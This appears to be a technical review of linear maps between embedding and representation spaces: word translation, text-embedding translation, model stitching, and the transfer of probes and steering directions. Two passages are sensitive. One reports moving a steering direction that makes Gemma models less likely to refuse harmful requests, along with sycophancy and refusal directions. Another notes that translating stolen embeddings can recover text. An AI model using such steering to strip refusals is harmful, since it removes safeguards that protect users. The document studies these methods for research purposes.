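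Two distant languages may share mostly coarse structure. When Søgaard and colleagues cut the vectors from 300 dimensions to 40, the score of the method without a dictionary fell to 50.3% for Spanish but rose to 15.3% for Finnish and 24.2% for Greek. *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (2020) likewise reports that two languages' networks of nearest neighbours become more similar in fewer dimensions.

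### One map or several

If the relation between two languages' word vectors were linear, the same matrix would work everywhere in the space. Nakashole and Flauger (2018), in *Characterizing Departures from Linearity in Word Translation*, tested this by picking seven English words and collecting the neighbourhood of each, meaning all words with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to it. They fitted one linear map to German for each neighbourhood and another for all seven together, without restricting the maps to rotations. The table shows the percentage of words whose correct translation was among the first ten guesses.

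| Neighbourhood | One map for all seven | Map from "multivitamins" | Neighbourhood's own map |
|---|---|---|---|
| multivitamins | 58.3 | 68.2 | 68.2 |
| antibiotic | 61.1 | 67.3 | 72.7 |
| disease | 69.3 | 59.2 | 73.4 |
| blowflies | 71.4 | 28.4 | 73.2 |
| dinosaur | 63.2 | 14.7 | 77.1 |
| orchids | 73.7 | 19.3 | 78.0 |
| copenhagen | 38.5 | 31.2 | 67.4 |

The map fitted to words around "multivitamins" works for words near "antibiotics" but fails for words near "dinosaurs". The matrices also become less alike as the neighbourhoods get further apart. Nakashole and Flauger conclude that the underlying map is non-linear.

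The middle column is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because a matrix fitted on one neighbourhood can fail on others even when one linear map is right for all of them. Suppose the true map leaves every vector unchanged, and the words in one neighbourhood differ only along the first axis. Those words don't determine what the matrix should do to the second axis, so the fitted matrix could be badly wrong there. Real neighbourhoods are less extreme, but each covers only part of the space.

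The comparison between the first and last columns is more convincing. The shared map averages 62% and the local maps 73%, whereas if the relation were truly linear, the shared map should do at least as well because it has more data. It does worst on "copenhagen". In the same experiment from English to Portuguese, the gap was widest around two personal names, where the shared map scored 44.0% and 32.3% and the local maps 72.3% and 56.3%. For several Swedish neighbourhoods, though, the shared map was slightly better. A single linear map therefore seems to be a good approximation over much of the vocabulary but a poor one in some regions, particularly among names. *Understanding Linearity of Cross-Lingual Word Embedding Mappings* (2020) describes a similar pattern in later work, where non-linear maps did better in many settings but not all.

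### Text embeddings

Search systems use *text embeddings*, single vectors that represent whole passages. Translating these between models without matched examples is harder than translating word vectors, because two collections of passages may have none in common, whereas two vocabularies largely cover the same things. Such translation also poses a security risk, since someone who steals a database of embeddings from an unknown model could translate them into a known model's space and recover some of the text.

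Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this with a method called vec2vec. They trained it on two non-overlapping sets of a million short passages each. Its non-linear networks map the vectors of both models into a shared space and from there into either model's own space. The training uses discriminators, along with penalties for failing to reproduce a vector, for failing to recover it after a round trip through the other model's space, and for changing the dot products between vectors. For one pair of models, dropping any one of the round-trip penalty, the dot-product penalty or the discriminator in the shared space reduced accuracy from 91% to zero.

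Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, replaced all this with a linear map. He subtracts each model's average vector, scales the resulting vectors to length one, and sorts each model's vectors into 20 clusters. He then pairs the clusters across the two spaces so that the similarities between clusters in one space best match those in the other. He repeats this 30 times and describes every passage by its similarity to the matched cluster centres. He treats passages with similar descriptions as approximate pairs for a Procrustes fit, which he then refines much as Conneau and colleagues did. The final map is an average of orthogonal matrices, so it is close to a rotation. The method needed 60,000 passages and less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, compared with one to seven days on a graphics processor for vec2vec.

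The table shows the percentage of translated vectors that were closer to the right passage than to any of 8,191 others. GTR, E5, GTE, Stella and Granite are embedding models.

| From and to | Vectors left unchanged | vec2vec | Dar's linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 0 | 99 | 99 |
| Stella to GTR | 0 | 100 | 96 |
| GTR to E5 | 0 | 84 | 98 |
| E5 to GTR | 0 | 82 | 96 |
| GTE to E5 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
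| E5 to Stella | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Across all 20 combinations, the linear map scored between 96% and 100%. That is good evidence that vec2vec did not need its non-linear layers for this task.

The last two rows need no translation. E5, GTE and Stella are all built on BERT and have presumably kept enough of its coordinates to be compatible already. Six of the 20 combinations pair two of these models, so they can't show whether separately trained models converge.

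The results are also for passages from the dataset used in training, a collection of search queries with answers from Wikipedia. On medical records, vec2vec's accuracy between models with different foundations ranged from 1% to 60%. When vec2vec translated to or from CLIP, a model trained on images and captions together, its accuracy ranged from 0% to 72%. Dar repeated the main experiment but not these harder ones, so it is unclear whether a linear map would generalise better or worse than vec2vec.

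### From images to words

*Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (2022) trained a single linear layer to map the output of an image encoder into the input space of GPT-J, a separately trained language model with six billion parameters, so that GPT-J could write captions. The researchers hypothesized that the two models represent concepts in the same way, up to a linear transformation. They expected CLIP's image encoder to be easier to connect than one trained on images alone, because CLIP has already learned to match images with text.

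Captioning is a looser test than word translation. A Spanish word has a vector that the mapped English vector should match, but a picture has no correct vector in GPT-J's input space. Training can use any linear map that leads GPT-J to write the right words, and GPT-J has many non-linear layers in which to interpret the map's output. A good caption would therefore show that GPT-J can use the image features after a linear map, but not that the distances between concepts are similar in the two models.

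Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, review linear maps between text, images, speech and brain recordings. They argue that if a simple linear map can align two spaces, the spaces are nearly isomorphic, meaning they have the same organisation. But some of their evidence does not fully support that conclusion. In a study of satellite pictures and written descriptions of neighbourhoods, the median cosine after alignment was about 0.60. They also count vec2vec as a success for simple transformations, although its map is a multi-layer network.

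Ramidi and Scharp reject a more ambitious claim, the Platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and others, which they read as saying that the shared structure represents reality at its most fundamental level. They object that the words for "dragon" in English and Portuguese have similar neighbours, such as "serpent" and "monster", although there are no dragons for the vectors to represent. This objection seems right, and similar habits of writing about dragons in the two languages would be enough to explain the match.

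### Does a working map mean a shared structure?

Linear maps can flatten a space, although Ramidi and Scharp describe them as rotating, scaling or shifting vectors without much change to their relationships. Their description is true of rotations. Mikolov and colleagues got their best English-to-Spanish results with 800-dimensional English vectors and 200-dimensional Spanish ones, so their matrix discarded at least 600 dimensions. For the opposite direction, they used 800 dimensions for Spanish and 300 for English. The English-to-Spanish matrix could show that the English vectors contained enough information to locate the Spanish ones, but not that the two spaces had the same structure. A rotation avoids this problem because it can always be reversed.

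A rotation that translates words accurately can still leave most of their neighbours wrong. Søgaard and colleagues took ten random samples of frequent English nouns and their Spanish translations, and linked each word to its nearest neighbours within its own language. The pattern of links was the same in both languages for only one of the ten samples, although English–Spanish was their best pair for translation. Translation can still work because a word only has to land closer to its translation than to anything else, and the words around it may be arranged quite differently. They also measured how much these patterns differed for eight language pairs, and pairs with more similar patterns were translated more accurately, with a correlation of 0.89.

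Dar's results allow a rough estimate of how partial the match can be. After he subtracts the average vectors, the mean cosine between a translated vector and the right one is between 0.49 and 0.71. For centred vectors of length one, the best common scaling of the predictions gives a forward R² equal to the square of the mean cosine, or about 0.24 to 0.50. The map thus finds the right passage at least 96% of the time while predicting at most half of the variance. This is less surprising than it sounds. In 768 dimensions, the closest of 8,191 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.14 with the translated vector. Real passages resemble one another more than random directions do, but the right one can still win by a wide margin with a cosine of 0.5. (A linear map fitted to true pairs would predict more of the variance, so these figures do not limit what linear maps can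 achieve.)

Cosine similarity can be very misleading if the vectors aren't centred. In translating GTR embeddings to E5, vec2vec and a baseline both produced vectors with an average cosine of 0.83 with the correct ones, even though the baseline identified almost none of the passages correctly. Dar notes that the average vector makes up 30% to 70% of a typical vector's length, so even unrelated passages can look similar.

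The choice of measure also affects how closely image and text representations appear to agree. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) compares vision and language models on ImageNet pictures and long captions of them, using the agreement between two vision models as a ceiling. On linear CKA, a measure dominated by the main directions of variation, agreement between vision and language reached 83% to 92% of that ceiling. It reached only 51% to 58% on a stricter measure, which tests whether both models rank all pairs of items in the same order of similarity. Among items of the same class, agreement on this stricter measure rose to 77% to 85% of the ceiling.

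## Linear maps between language models

For language models, a theorem predicts when a linear map must exist. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that training determines the representations of a large family of models up to a linear transformation. The usual design for language models belongs to this family. No two real models fully meet the conditions, so researchers have also tested linear maps directly, by using them to carry probes and steering directions from one model to another. (A steering direction is a vector that one adds to a representation to change the network's behaviour in a chosen way.)

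### Equal predictions imply a linear map

At its last layer, a language model has a representation $f(x)$ of the text $x$ so far. Every possible next token $y$ (a word or part of a word) has its own output vector $g(y)$. The model scores each token by the dot product of the two vectors and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\left(f(x)\cdot g(y)\right)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\left(f(x)\cdot g(y')\right)}.$$

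Suppose a second model, with representations $f'$ and output vectors $g'$, also has $d$ dimensions and gives exactly the same probabilities for every text and token. Pick one token $y_0$ as a reference. Dividing $p(y \mid x)$ by $p(y_0 \mid x)$ cancels the sum in the denominator, so

$$\log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y_0 \mid x)} = f(x)\cdot\left(g(y)-g(y_0)\right).$$

The left-hand side is the same for both models, and therefore

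$$f(x)\cdot\left(g(y)-g(y_0)\right) = f'(x)\cdot\left(g'(y)-g'(y_0)\right).$$

Each token $y$ gives one such equation. Now take $d$ tokens besides the reference, and write the differences $g(y_i)-g(y_0)$ as the rows of a matrix $L$ and the differences $g'(y_i)-g'(y_0)$ as the rows of $L'$. The $d$ equations become $Lf(x) = L'f'(x)$. If the second model's output vectors are varied enough, some choice of tokens makes $L'$ invertible, and

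$$f'(x) = A\,f(x), \qquad A = L'^{-1}L.$$

The matrix $A$ depends only on the output vectors, so it is the same for every text. The argument is similar to the one for word vectors, with a table of log-ratios instead of the table of co-occurrences.

$A$ does not have to be a rotation. Suppose $f(x)$ is (1, 2) and a token's output vector differs from the reference by (3, 1), which gives a log-ratio of 5. If a second model doubles the first coordinate of every representation and halves it in every output vector, the log-ratio is $2\times1.5+2\times1$, which is still 5. All the probabilities stay the same, but the distances between representations change. So equal predictions alone are no reason to expect two models to place texts at the same distances from one another.

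In this example, the output vectors shrink along the axis on which the representations stretch. In general, if the representations fill all $d$ dimensions, substituting $f'(x) = Af(x)$ into the equation above gives

$$g'(y)-g'(y_0) = (A^{-1})^\top\left(g(y)-g(y_0)\right).$$

Representations change by $A$, and the vectors that read them change by the transpose of its inverse.

### Models that are only nearly equal

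Real models never make exactly the same predictions. Roeder and colleagues found in experiments that learned representations come closer to being linearly related as the models and datasets grow. But similar predictions don't guarantee this. If the second model's log-ratios differ from the first's by an error $e(x)$, the proof gives

$$f'(x) = A\,f(x) + L'^{-1}e(x).$$

The inverse can turn a small error into a large one if the output vectors hardly vary in some direction.

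The errors themselves may also be large, because training only weakly constrains the log-ratios of unlikely tokens. Suppose one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion. The token's log-ratio with a common token then differs by about 6.9 between the models, but this adds only about six millionths of a nat to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another. For a model with 4,096 dimensions, the proof needs 4,097 tokens, and nearly all of them will be unlikely after any given text. Two models could therefore have almost the same average loss even if no matrix relates their representations well.

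The theorem also requires equal dimensions. If a model's representations and output vectors both span $d$ dimensions, its table of log-ratios for all texts and tokens has rank $d$, meaning $d$ independent rows. Two models of different widths therefore can't have the same table if each uses all its dimensions. The models must also have the same vocabulary, which is rare for models from different developers.

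Finally, the proof applies only to the last layer, where the representation is multiplied by the output vectors. Two networks could have linearly related representations there but compute them in quite different ways. The theorem doesn't guarantee a linear map between middle layers, so finding one that works there is more informative.

### Joining two models in the middle

Chen and colleagues tested their maps by stitching two models together. They ran the early layers of the first model, mapped the resulting vectors into the second model's space, and ran the second model's remaining layers on them. The two models in each pair came from the same family, with the same vocabulary and training data. The table gives the average loss on internet text, where lower is better.

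| Pair | Small model alone | Large model alone | Small, then large | Large, then small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues describe these losses as close to those of the intact models. But every stitched model did worse than the small model alone, though only barely when GPT-2 medium continued from GPT-2 small. For Gemma, switching to the larger model partway through raised the loss by 0.92 compared with the large model alone, so the stitched model gave the correct token about 40% as much probability on a typical prediction. Predictions remained far better than chance, so the maps preserve a lot, but they lose enough to cancel the benefit of the larger model.

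Mapping the small model's vectors into the larger model's space and back raised the small model's loss by less than 1%. This is weaker evidence of similarity than it looks, because a linear map can place a small space inside any larger one, and a second linear map can recover it exactly, even if the two spaces have nothing in common.

Chen and colleagues also transferred *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that rewrite each representation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Each entry in the list is a feature, with one vector that detects it and another that the autoencoder adds to the sum when the feature is present. To use the small model's autoencoder on the large model, one can map the large model's representation into the small model's space, apply the autoencoder and map the result back. Since the maps are linear, the three steps together form a new autoencoder in the larger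 space.

Without further training, the transferred autoencoders worked poorly, leaving up to 42% of the variance unexplained for Gemma. This is partly because they can only reconstruct vectors within a subspace with the same dimension as the small model's space. They were more useful as a starting point for training. For the Pythia pair, starting from the transferred autoencoder reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less computation than training from scratch.

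The maps transferred some kinds of feature better than others. Chen and colleagues used another language model to rewrite sentences, keeping their structure but changing their content, so a sentence about buying fruit might become one about fostering animals. They called a feature structural if it stayed active across the rewrites, as one that responds to the last comma in a list would, and semantic if it did not. Between the two GPT-2 models, structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either well or badly, a difference that a single score for the whole map does not show.

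A probe trained on the smaller Pythia model was about as accurate on vectors mapped from the larger model as a probe trained directly on the larger model, averaged over eight yes-or-no tasks. Chen and colleagues calculated steering directions for switching Gemma's answers from English to other European languages and moved them between the two models. A transferred direction worked about as well as the model's own for some languages and hardly at all for others, with better results for more common languages.

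### Steering a large model with a small one

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose an explanation for why such maps should exist. They suggest that models trained on similar data share a universal space of features, and that each model's representation space is a linear projection of it. If $u$ is the vector in the universal space, then, leaving out constants, the source model has $h_S = P_S u$ and the target model has $h_T = P_T u$. They conclude that

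$$h_T = P_T P_S^{+} h_S,$$

where $P_S^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $P_S$, the closest thing to an inverse that a non-invertible matrix has.

That conclusion does not follow in general, because a pseudo-inverse cannot restore what a projection has discarded. Suppose the universal space has three independent coordinates, and one model keeps the first two while the other keeps the last two. A linear map from the first model to the second can copy the shared coordinate but cannot recover the third. The explanation therefore predicts a partial match, which Chen and colleagues' losses also suggest.

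Bello and colleagues support their explanation with a fit between the feature lists of two sparse autoencoders, one for Gemma 2 2B and one for Gemma 2 9B. They mapped the larger model's 16,384 vectors to the smaller model's by least squares and took the total error of about 114 as strong evidence of a linear relation. But if each vector has length one, as is usual for such lists, the size of the whole table is only $\sqrt{16384}=128$. The larger model's vectors have 3,584 coordinates, so a least-squares fit to 16,384 unrelated vectors would explain about 22% of the squared size by chance and leave an error of about 113. The reported error is therefore about what two unrelated lists would give. (Random matrices gave much larger errors in their comparison, perhaps because their entries were larger.)

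Their steering experiments are more relevant. They fitted a linear map from Gemma 2 2B to 9B on ten million tokens of The Pile, a large text collection, and used it to transfer steering directions for 13 multiple-choice tasks, such as whether the model agrees with narcissistic statements. For each question, they compared the 9B model's preference between two answers when steered with its own direction and with the transferred one. The average correlation ranged from 0.73 to 0.98 across tasks.

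These correlations probably overstate how well steering transfers. Bello and colleagues calculated them across the questions in a task, and a model prefers some answers much more strongly than others even without steering. At a steering strength of zero, the correlation would be perfect for any direction. The high correlations may partly reflect these existing preferences, and steering with random directions of the same strength would show how much.

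Their refusal test avoids this problem because it measures a change in behaviour. They used instruction-tuned versions of the same models, a map fitted partly on chat data, and a direction that makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. The transferred direction had about the same effect as the target model's own, whether it came from the smaller or the larger model. The test was small, with only 15 responses at each strength, and GPT-4.1 judged the responses.

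Linear maps do not always work this well. Bello and colleagues note that concurrent work by Oozeer and others reported mixed or negative results with linear maps and mainly used a non-linear autoencoder instead.

### Probes and steering directions need different maps

A probe and a steering direction are both lists of numbers, one for each dimension, but a map between two models has to treat them differently. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fitted one linear map from model A to model B and a separate one back:

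$$h_B \approx M_{A\to B}\,h_A + b_{A\to B}, \qquad h_A \approx M_{B\to A}\,h_B + b_{B\to A}.$$

A steering direction $\delta$ is a displacement, which moves A's representation from $h_A$ to $h_A+\delta$. Mapping both points into B's space and subtracting one from the other cancels the constant, leaving

$$\delta_B = M_{A\to B}\,\delta.$$

A probe $w_A$ turns a representation into a score, $w_A\cdot h_A$. To use it on model B, one has to turn B's representation into the kind of vector the probe expects, which requires the reverse map:

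$$w_A\cdot h_A \approx w_A\cdot\left(M_{B\to A}\,h_B\right) + \text{constant} = \left(M_{B\to A}^\top w_A\right)\cdot h_B + \text{constant}.$$

So the probe for model B is $M_{B\to A}^\top w_A$. The output vectors in the theorem follow the same rule, since they also turn a representation into scores. Chen and colleagues' autoencoders use both rules, one for the vectors that detect features and the other for the vectors that add them.

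For example, suppose B's first coordinate is ten times A's and their second coordinates are equal. A steering direction of (1, 1) in A becomes (10, 1) in B. A probe of (1, 1), which adds A's two coordinates, becomes (0.1, 1), because the 0.1 cancels the scaling. Using (10, 1) as the probe would give A's first coordinate a hundred times the weight of its second. Steering directions and probes transform the same way only if the map is a rotation.

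In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, probes transferred to Gemma with the rule for steering directions achieved at most 17% of the above-chance performance of Gemma's own probe, and one did worse than chance. Probes transferred with the rule for probes achieved 86% to 91%. For steering, the rule for steering directions did better than the rule for probes in all twelve comparisons.

In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) fitted a least-squares map between two models' output vectors, using 100,000 tokens, and applied it to steering directions from the middle layers. This looks surprising because output vectors follow the rule for probes, so the map should carry steering directions correctly only if the relation between the two models is close to a rotation, apart from an overall change of scale.

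The linear maps between the models that Lee, Weber and colleagues steered may well be close to rotations. A rotation would exactly preserve the cosine similarities between tokens' vectors, and the researchers compared these similarities for 20,000 tokens in different models of the same family. The similarities were highly correlated for most GPT-2 and Llama 3 models, provided they used the output vectors for the larger Llama models, which have separate vectors for input and output. The correlations were low for Gemma 2, and the steering tests covered only GPT-2 and Llama 3.

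In those tests, they moved directions for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, from Llama models with one and three billion parameters to one with eight billion. They also used transferred directions to reduce toxic language in GPT-2 models on 1,199 prompts. In most cases, the transferred directions had effects similar to those of the target model's own directions. This suggests that output vectors carry some information about how middle layers are related, which the theorem does not guarantee. However, the method may depend on the two models being unusually similar.

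Bello and colleagues' method also departs from the rule for displacements by adding the map's constant to every transferred steering direction, although the constant should cancel. Every transferred direction therefore includes the same extra vector, unrelated to the behaviour in question.

### The best probe and the best steering direction

Even within a single model, the direction that detects a concept best may not be the one that changes the model's behaviour most. Suppose a concept shifts the average representation by (1, 1), but among examples of the same class the first coordinate has a variance of 9 and the second a variance of 1. The most accurate linear probe has the direction (1/9, 1), which gives more weight to the less noisy coordinate. It separates the two classes by 1.05 standard deviations, compared with 0.63 for a probe along (1, 1). But if the network's later layers respond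 to movement along (1, 1), only part of a push along the probe's direction affects them.

Sadeghi and Becker tested a whole range of directions between these two. If $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the average representations with and without the concept, and $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within the classes, their directions are

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu.$$

When $\lambda$ is small, the direction puts little weight on coordinates that vary a lot within each class, as an accurate probe should. As $\lambda$ grows, the direction approaches the mean difference $\Delta\mu$, which researchers commonly use for steering.

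They studied truth and sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, using true and false answers to questions for truth and positive and negative restaurant and business reviews for sentiment. They scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. For steering, they measured how far a direction moved the model's preference towards true answers or positive words. Stronger steering usually has a larger effect, so they compared all directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount.

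In all six combinations of model and concept, the best probe used a $\lambda$ near the average within-class variance per dimension and had an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.98. The best steering directions used a $\lambda$ at least ten times that variance, which put them much closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, the direction near the best probe steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as the mean difference. Gemma's mean difference was nearly useless as a probe for truthfulness, with an AUROC of 0.596, but it still changed the model's answers.

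The pattern held for 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer. The exception was an early layer of Llama, where the mean difference did not steer the model towards the truth at all. In 55 of the 59, no direction was both about as good as the best probe and about as good as the best steering direction.

It is less clear which direction steers best. For sentiment, a direction between the two extremes initially steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the mean difference. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for probing and steering, this advantage disappeared in two of the three models, but the gap between the best probe and the best steering direction remained in all six combinations.

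A simple model in which the network responds only to the part of a push that lies along $\Delta\mu$ explains much of this. The model predicts a direction's effect from its angle to $\Delta\mu$ and the push strength at which it reaches the allowed side effect. The predicted and measured effects had correlations of 0.91 to 1.00 across the range of directions. An accurate probe may therefore have found a direction that mostly avoids noise rather than the one the network uses.

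### Comparing what transfers between families

Sadeghi and Becker then transferred both kinds of direction between all three models. They fitted the maps on 12,800 Wikipedia passages without any labels for truthfulness or sentiment, so the maps could not have memorised the labels, which is the main worry about part-of-speech probes. The reason to keep the maps linear here is instead that a nonlinear map would change the same displacement differently at each point, leaving no single steering direction to transfer.

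The table shows each transferred direction's performance as a percentage of the performance of the target model's own direction. For probes, this percentage is calculated from AUROC above chance.

| From and to | Truthfulness: probe | Truthfulness: steering | Sentiment: probe | Sentiment: steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 81 | 64 | 89 | 93 |
| Llama to Gemma | 89 | 44 | 86 | 72 |
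| Qwen to Llama | 83 | 54 | 91 | 65 |
| Qwen to Gemma | 88 | 53 | 91 | 70 |
| Gemma to Llama | 91 | 62 | 91 | 70 |
| Gemma to Qwen | 89 | 69 | 91 | 81 |

Probes kept 81% to 91%, and steering kept less than the corresponding probe in 11 of the 12 cases. Sadeghi and Becker had decided in advance to count 80% or more as strong sharing and less than 50% as weak. By that standard, only one case showed strong sharing for probes and weak for steering. Two showed strong sharing for both, and the other nine were inconclusive, mostly because steering kept between 50% and 80%.

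The two percentages are not directly comparable. AUROC cannot exceed 1, and a probe near that limit can become noticeably worse without its score falling much. When Sadeghi and Becker instead measured the distance between the two classes in standard deviations, the transferred probes kept only 65% to 79% of that distance. The probes still kept more than steering did in nine of the 12 cases, including all six for truthfulness. The 12 cases come from only three models, so an oddity in one model affects eight of them.

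Transferred probes and transferred steering directions differed most clearly on a third concept, whether the model could answer a factual question. The probes kept 89% to 96% of their above-chance performance, while the steering directions kept 30% to 79% of their effect in making the model respond that it did not know.

The quality of the maps is a more serious concern. They predicted 48% to 70% of the variance on new Wikipedia passages but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. A poor map may also harm steering more than probing. The map from Gemma to Qwen predicted 13% of the variance on the truthfulness texts, yet a probe transferred from Qwen to Gemma with the map's transpose kept 88% of its performance. A probe only has to rank examples correctly along one direction, whereas an error in a steering direction changes the model's activations in unintended ways,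 and the resulting side effects count toward the allowed limit.

The results support Sadeghi and Becker's cautious conclusion that, under these maps, the models are more alike in how a concept can be read than in how it can be changed. They are weaker evidence that this is true of the models themselves. Refitting the maps on unlabelled texts similar to those in the truthfulness and sentiment tests would help show how much of the gap comes from the maps.

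## Image encoders: accurate linear probes on untrained networks

Several of the studies above used an untrained network as a control. This control becomes less informative as networks get wider, because a linear map can recover almost any smooth target from a wide enough network with random weights. Kutluozen and colleagues use this result from the theory of random features to argue that an accurate linear probe is weak evidence about how a representation is organised. They tested the argument on image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a vector.

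### Why random features are enough

In the XOR example, a linear probe succeeded once the representation contained the product of the two bits. A layer with random weights computes many nonlinear functions of its input, and with enough of them, some weighted sum comes close to that product.

The proof treats the layer's features as a random sample. Let $\psi_\omega(x)$ be a feature of the input $x$ with random weights $\omega$, such as one unit of an untrained layer, and assume that its size never exceeds $K$. Suppose the target $y$ is an average over all possible features, each multiplied by some coefficient $\beta(\omega)$:

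$$y(x) = \mathbb{E}_\omega\left[\beta(\omega)\,\psi_\omega(x)\right].$$

A layer of width $d$ has only $d$ of these features, but a linear probe can compute the average over that sample:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\beta(\omega_i)\,\psi_{\omega_i}(x).$$

As in an opinion poll, the expected squared error shrinks in proportion to the sample size. It is at most $K^2B^2/d$, where $B^2$ is the average of $\beta(\omega)^2$. For $k$ targets, the total squared error is therefore below $\epsilon$ with a probability of at least $1-\delta$ once

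$$d \ge \frac{k\,K^2B^2}{\epsilon\,\delta}.$$

For example, if there is one target with a variance of 1, the features are no larger than 1, and $B = 5$, then a forward R² of 0.95 with 95% probability requires at most $25/(0.05 \times 0.05) = 10{,}000$ random features. Far fewer are often enough.

A target is smooth here if $B$ is small, meaning moderate coefficients can build it. A target that changes abruptly between similar inputs needs larger coefficients and therefore more features. The theorem weakens the argument for linear probes when the target is smooth, such as an object's position in a picture. It does not weaken the factoring argument, because the remainder of a large number's smaller prime factor would presumably need an astronomical number of features.

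Li and colleagues suggested using a random function as the baseline for deciding whether a network has learned a world model. For a smooth target, the difference in forward R² between a trained network and a random one disappears as both get wider, even if training has completely reorganised the representation.

### Reverse R² and its ceiling

Kutluozen and colleagues contrast two representations of a target with two coordinates, such as a position in a square. In one, the representations form a nearly flat sheet, and position in the square accounts for almost all the variation. In the other, the sheet curves through hundreds of further dimensions, but its projection onto one particular plane is still an undistorted square. A linear probe uses only that projection, so forward R² is high in both cases.

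To distinguish them, they reverse the regression and predict the representation $h$ from the targets $y$. Least squares splits the representation into two parts,

$$h = Ay + \mu + \varepsilon,$$

where $\mu$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is whatever no linear function of the targets can predict. Since $\varepsilon$ is uncorrelated with $y$, the variances of the two parts add up to the variance of $h$. *Reverse R²* is the first part's share of the total:

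$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}\left(A\,\mathrm{Cov}(y)A^\top\right)}{\mathrm{tr}\left(A\,\mathrm{Cov}(y)A^\top\right) + \mathrm{tr}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\varepsilon)}.$$

The trace (tr) adds up the variances of all the coordinates. Suppose a layer has 100 coordinates, each with a variance of 1. Two of them store the two targets, and the other 98 are unrelated to the targets. Forward R² is 1, because a probe can copy the two coordinates, but reverse R² is 2/100. If the unrelated coordinates had a variance of 0.01 instead, reverse R² would be 2/2.98, or about 0.67.

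Reverse R² usually can't reach 1, even for a representation that gives the targets as much room as possible. A linear map from $r$ independent targets can only fill $r$ dimensions of the representation space, and no choice of $r$ dimensions holds more variance than the $r$ leading principal components (the perpendicular directions along which the representations vary most). If the variances along all the principal components are $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d$, then

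$$R^2_{\text{rev}} \le C_r = \frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_r}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_d}.$$

For example, if the variances are 5, 3, 1 and 1, the ceiling is 0.5 for one target and 0.8 for two. Dividing reverse R² by the ceiling gives the fraction of the attainable variance that the targets explain.

### A simulation with two targets

Kutluozen and colleagues first tried these measures on a problem where they knew the right answer. They drew two target values at random from a square and used 256 fixed random cosine functions to turn them into an input. A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units turned this input into a representation. They either left the network untrained or trained it, together with a linear readout, to predict the targets.

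The untrained network's forward R² was already close to 1 at a width of about 100. The table gives the results at a width of 1,024. The last column is for a probe fitted on points near the centre of the square and tested on points further out.

| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Ceiling | Forward R² further out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.00 | About 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
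| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Forward R² is the same for all three networks, although the targets account for about a fifth of the variance in one and almost all of it in another.

Dividing by the ceiling is less helpful here. The untrained network gets about 0.2 out of a possible 0.25, so the ratio would make it look much more like the trained networks. This removes part of the difference the simulation was meant to reveal, which is that the untrained network spreads its variance over hundreds of directions. Kutluozen and colleagues recommend reporting the ratio alongside reverse R², not in place of it.

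### Small weights and linear maps

*Weight decay* shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so a weight stays large only if the gradient of the loss keeps counteracting the shrinkage. Kutluozen and colleagues added it because they expected it to make the targets dominate the representation. A map needs large weights to recover a target from a direction along which the representation barely varies, so weight decay penalizes storing a target there.

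The same reasoning connects weights to reverse R² in general. For a single target with a variance of 1, write the representation as $h = ay + \mu + \varepsilon$ and let $V$ be its total variance, so that reverse R² is $\|a\|^2/V$. A perfect probe $w$ has to satisfy $w \cdot a = 1$, which requires $\|w\| \ge 1/\|a\|$. Therefore

$$\|w\|^2\,V \ge \frac{1}{R^2_{\text{rev}}}.$$

If the total variance is 1 and reverse R² is 0.01, every perfect probe has a squared length of at least 100. A perfect linear probe therefore guarantees a high reverse R² if its weights are small relative to the scale of the representation, but not if they can be arbitrarily large. Weight size and linearity are thus different measures of complexity, and the random-features theorem also depends on weight size. The number of features it requires grows with $B^2$, which also limits the expected squared length of the probe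 in the proof.

The simulation fits this explanation but doesn't establish it, because the weight decay applied to every layer, not just the readout. With the settings that Kutluozen and colleagues used, weight decay alone would shrink a weight to about 2% of its starting size by the end of training. It could therefore have raised reverse R² by erasing random features left over from the start of training. Penalising only the readout might not raise reverse R², because the network could shrink the readout weights by scaling up the whole representation, which doesn't affect reverse R².

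### Trained and untrained image encoders

To test real encoders, Kutluozen and colleagues drew 10,000 scenes, each with four people and two animals, in an underwater style and again in a Wild West style. The twelve targets were the horizontal position and depth of each figure. On these targets, DINOv3, which learned from photographs without labels, had the forward R² of 0.88 mentioned earlier. Before training, the same network had a forward R² of only 0.33.

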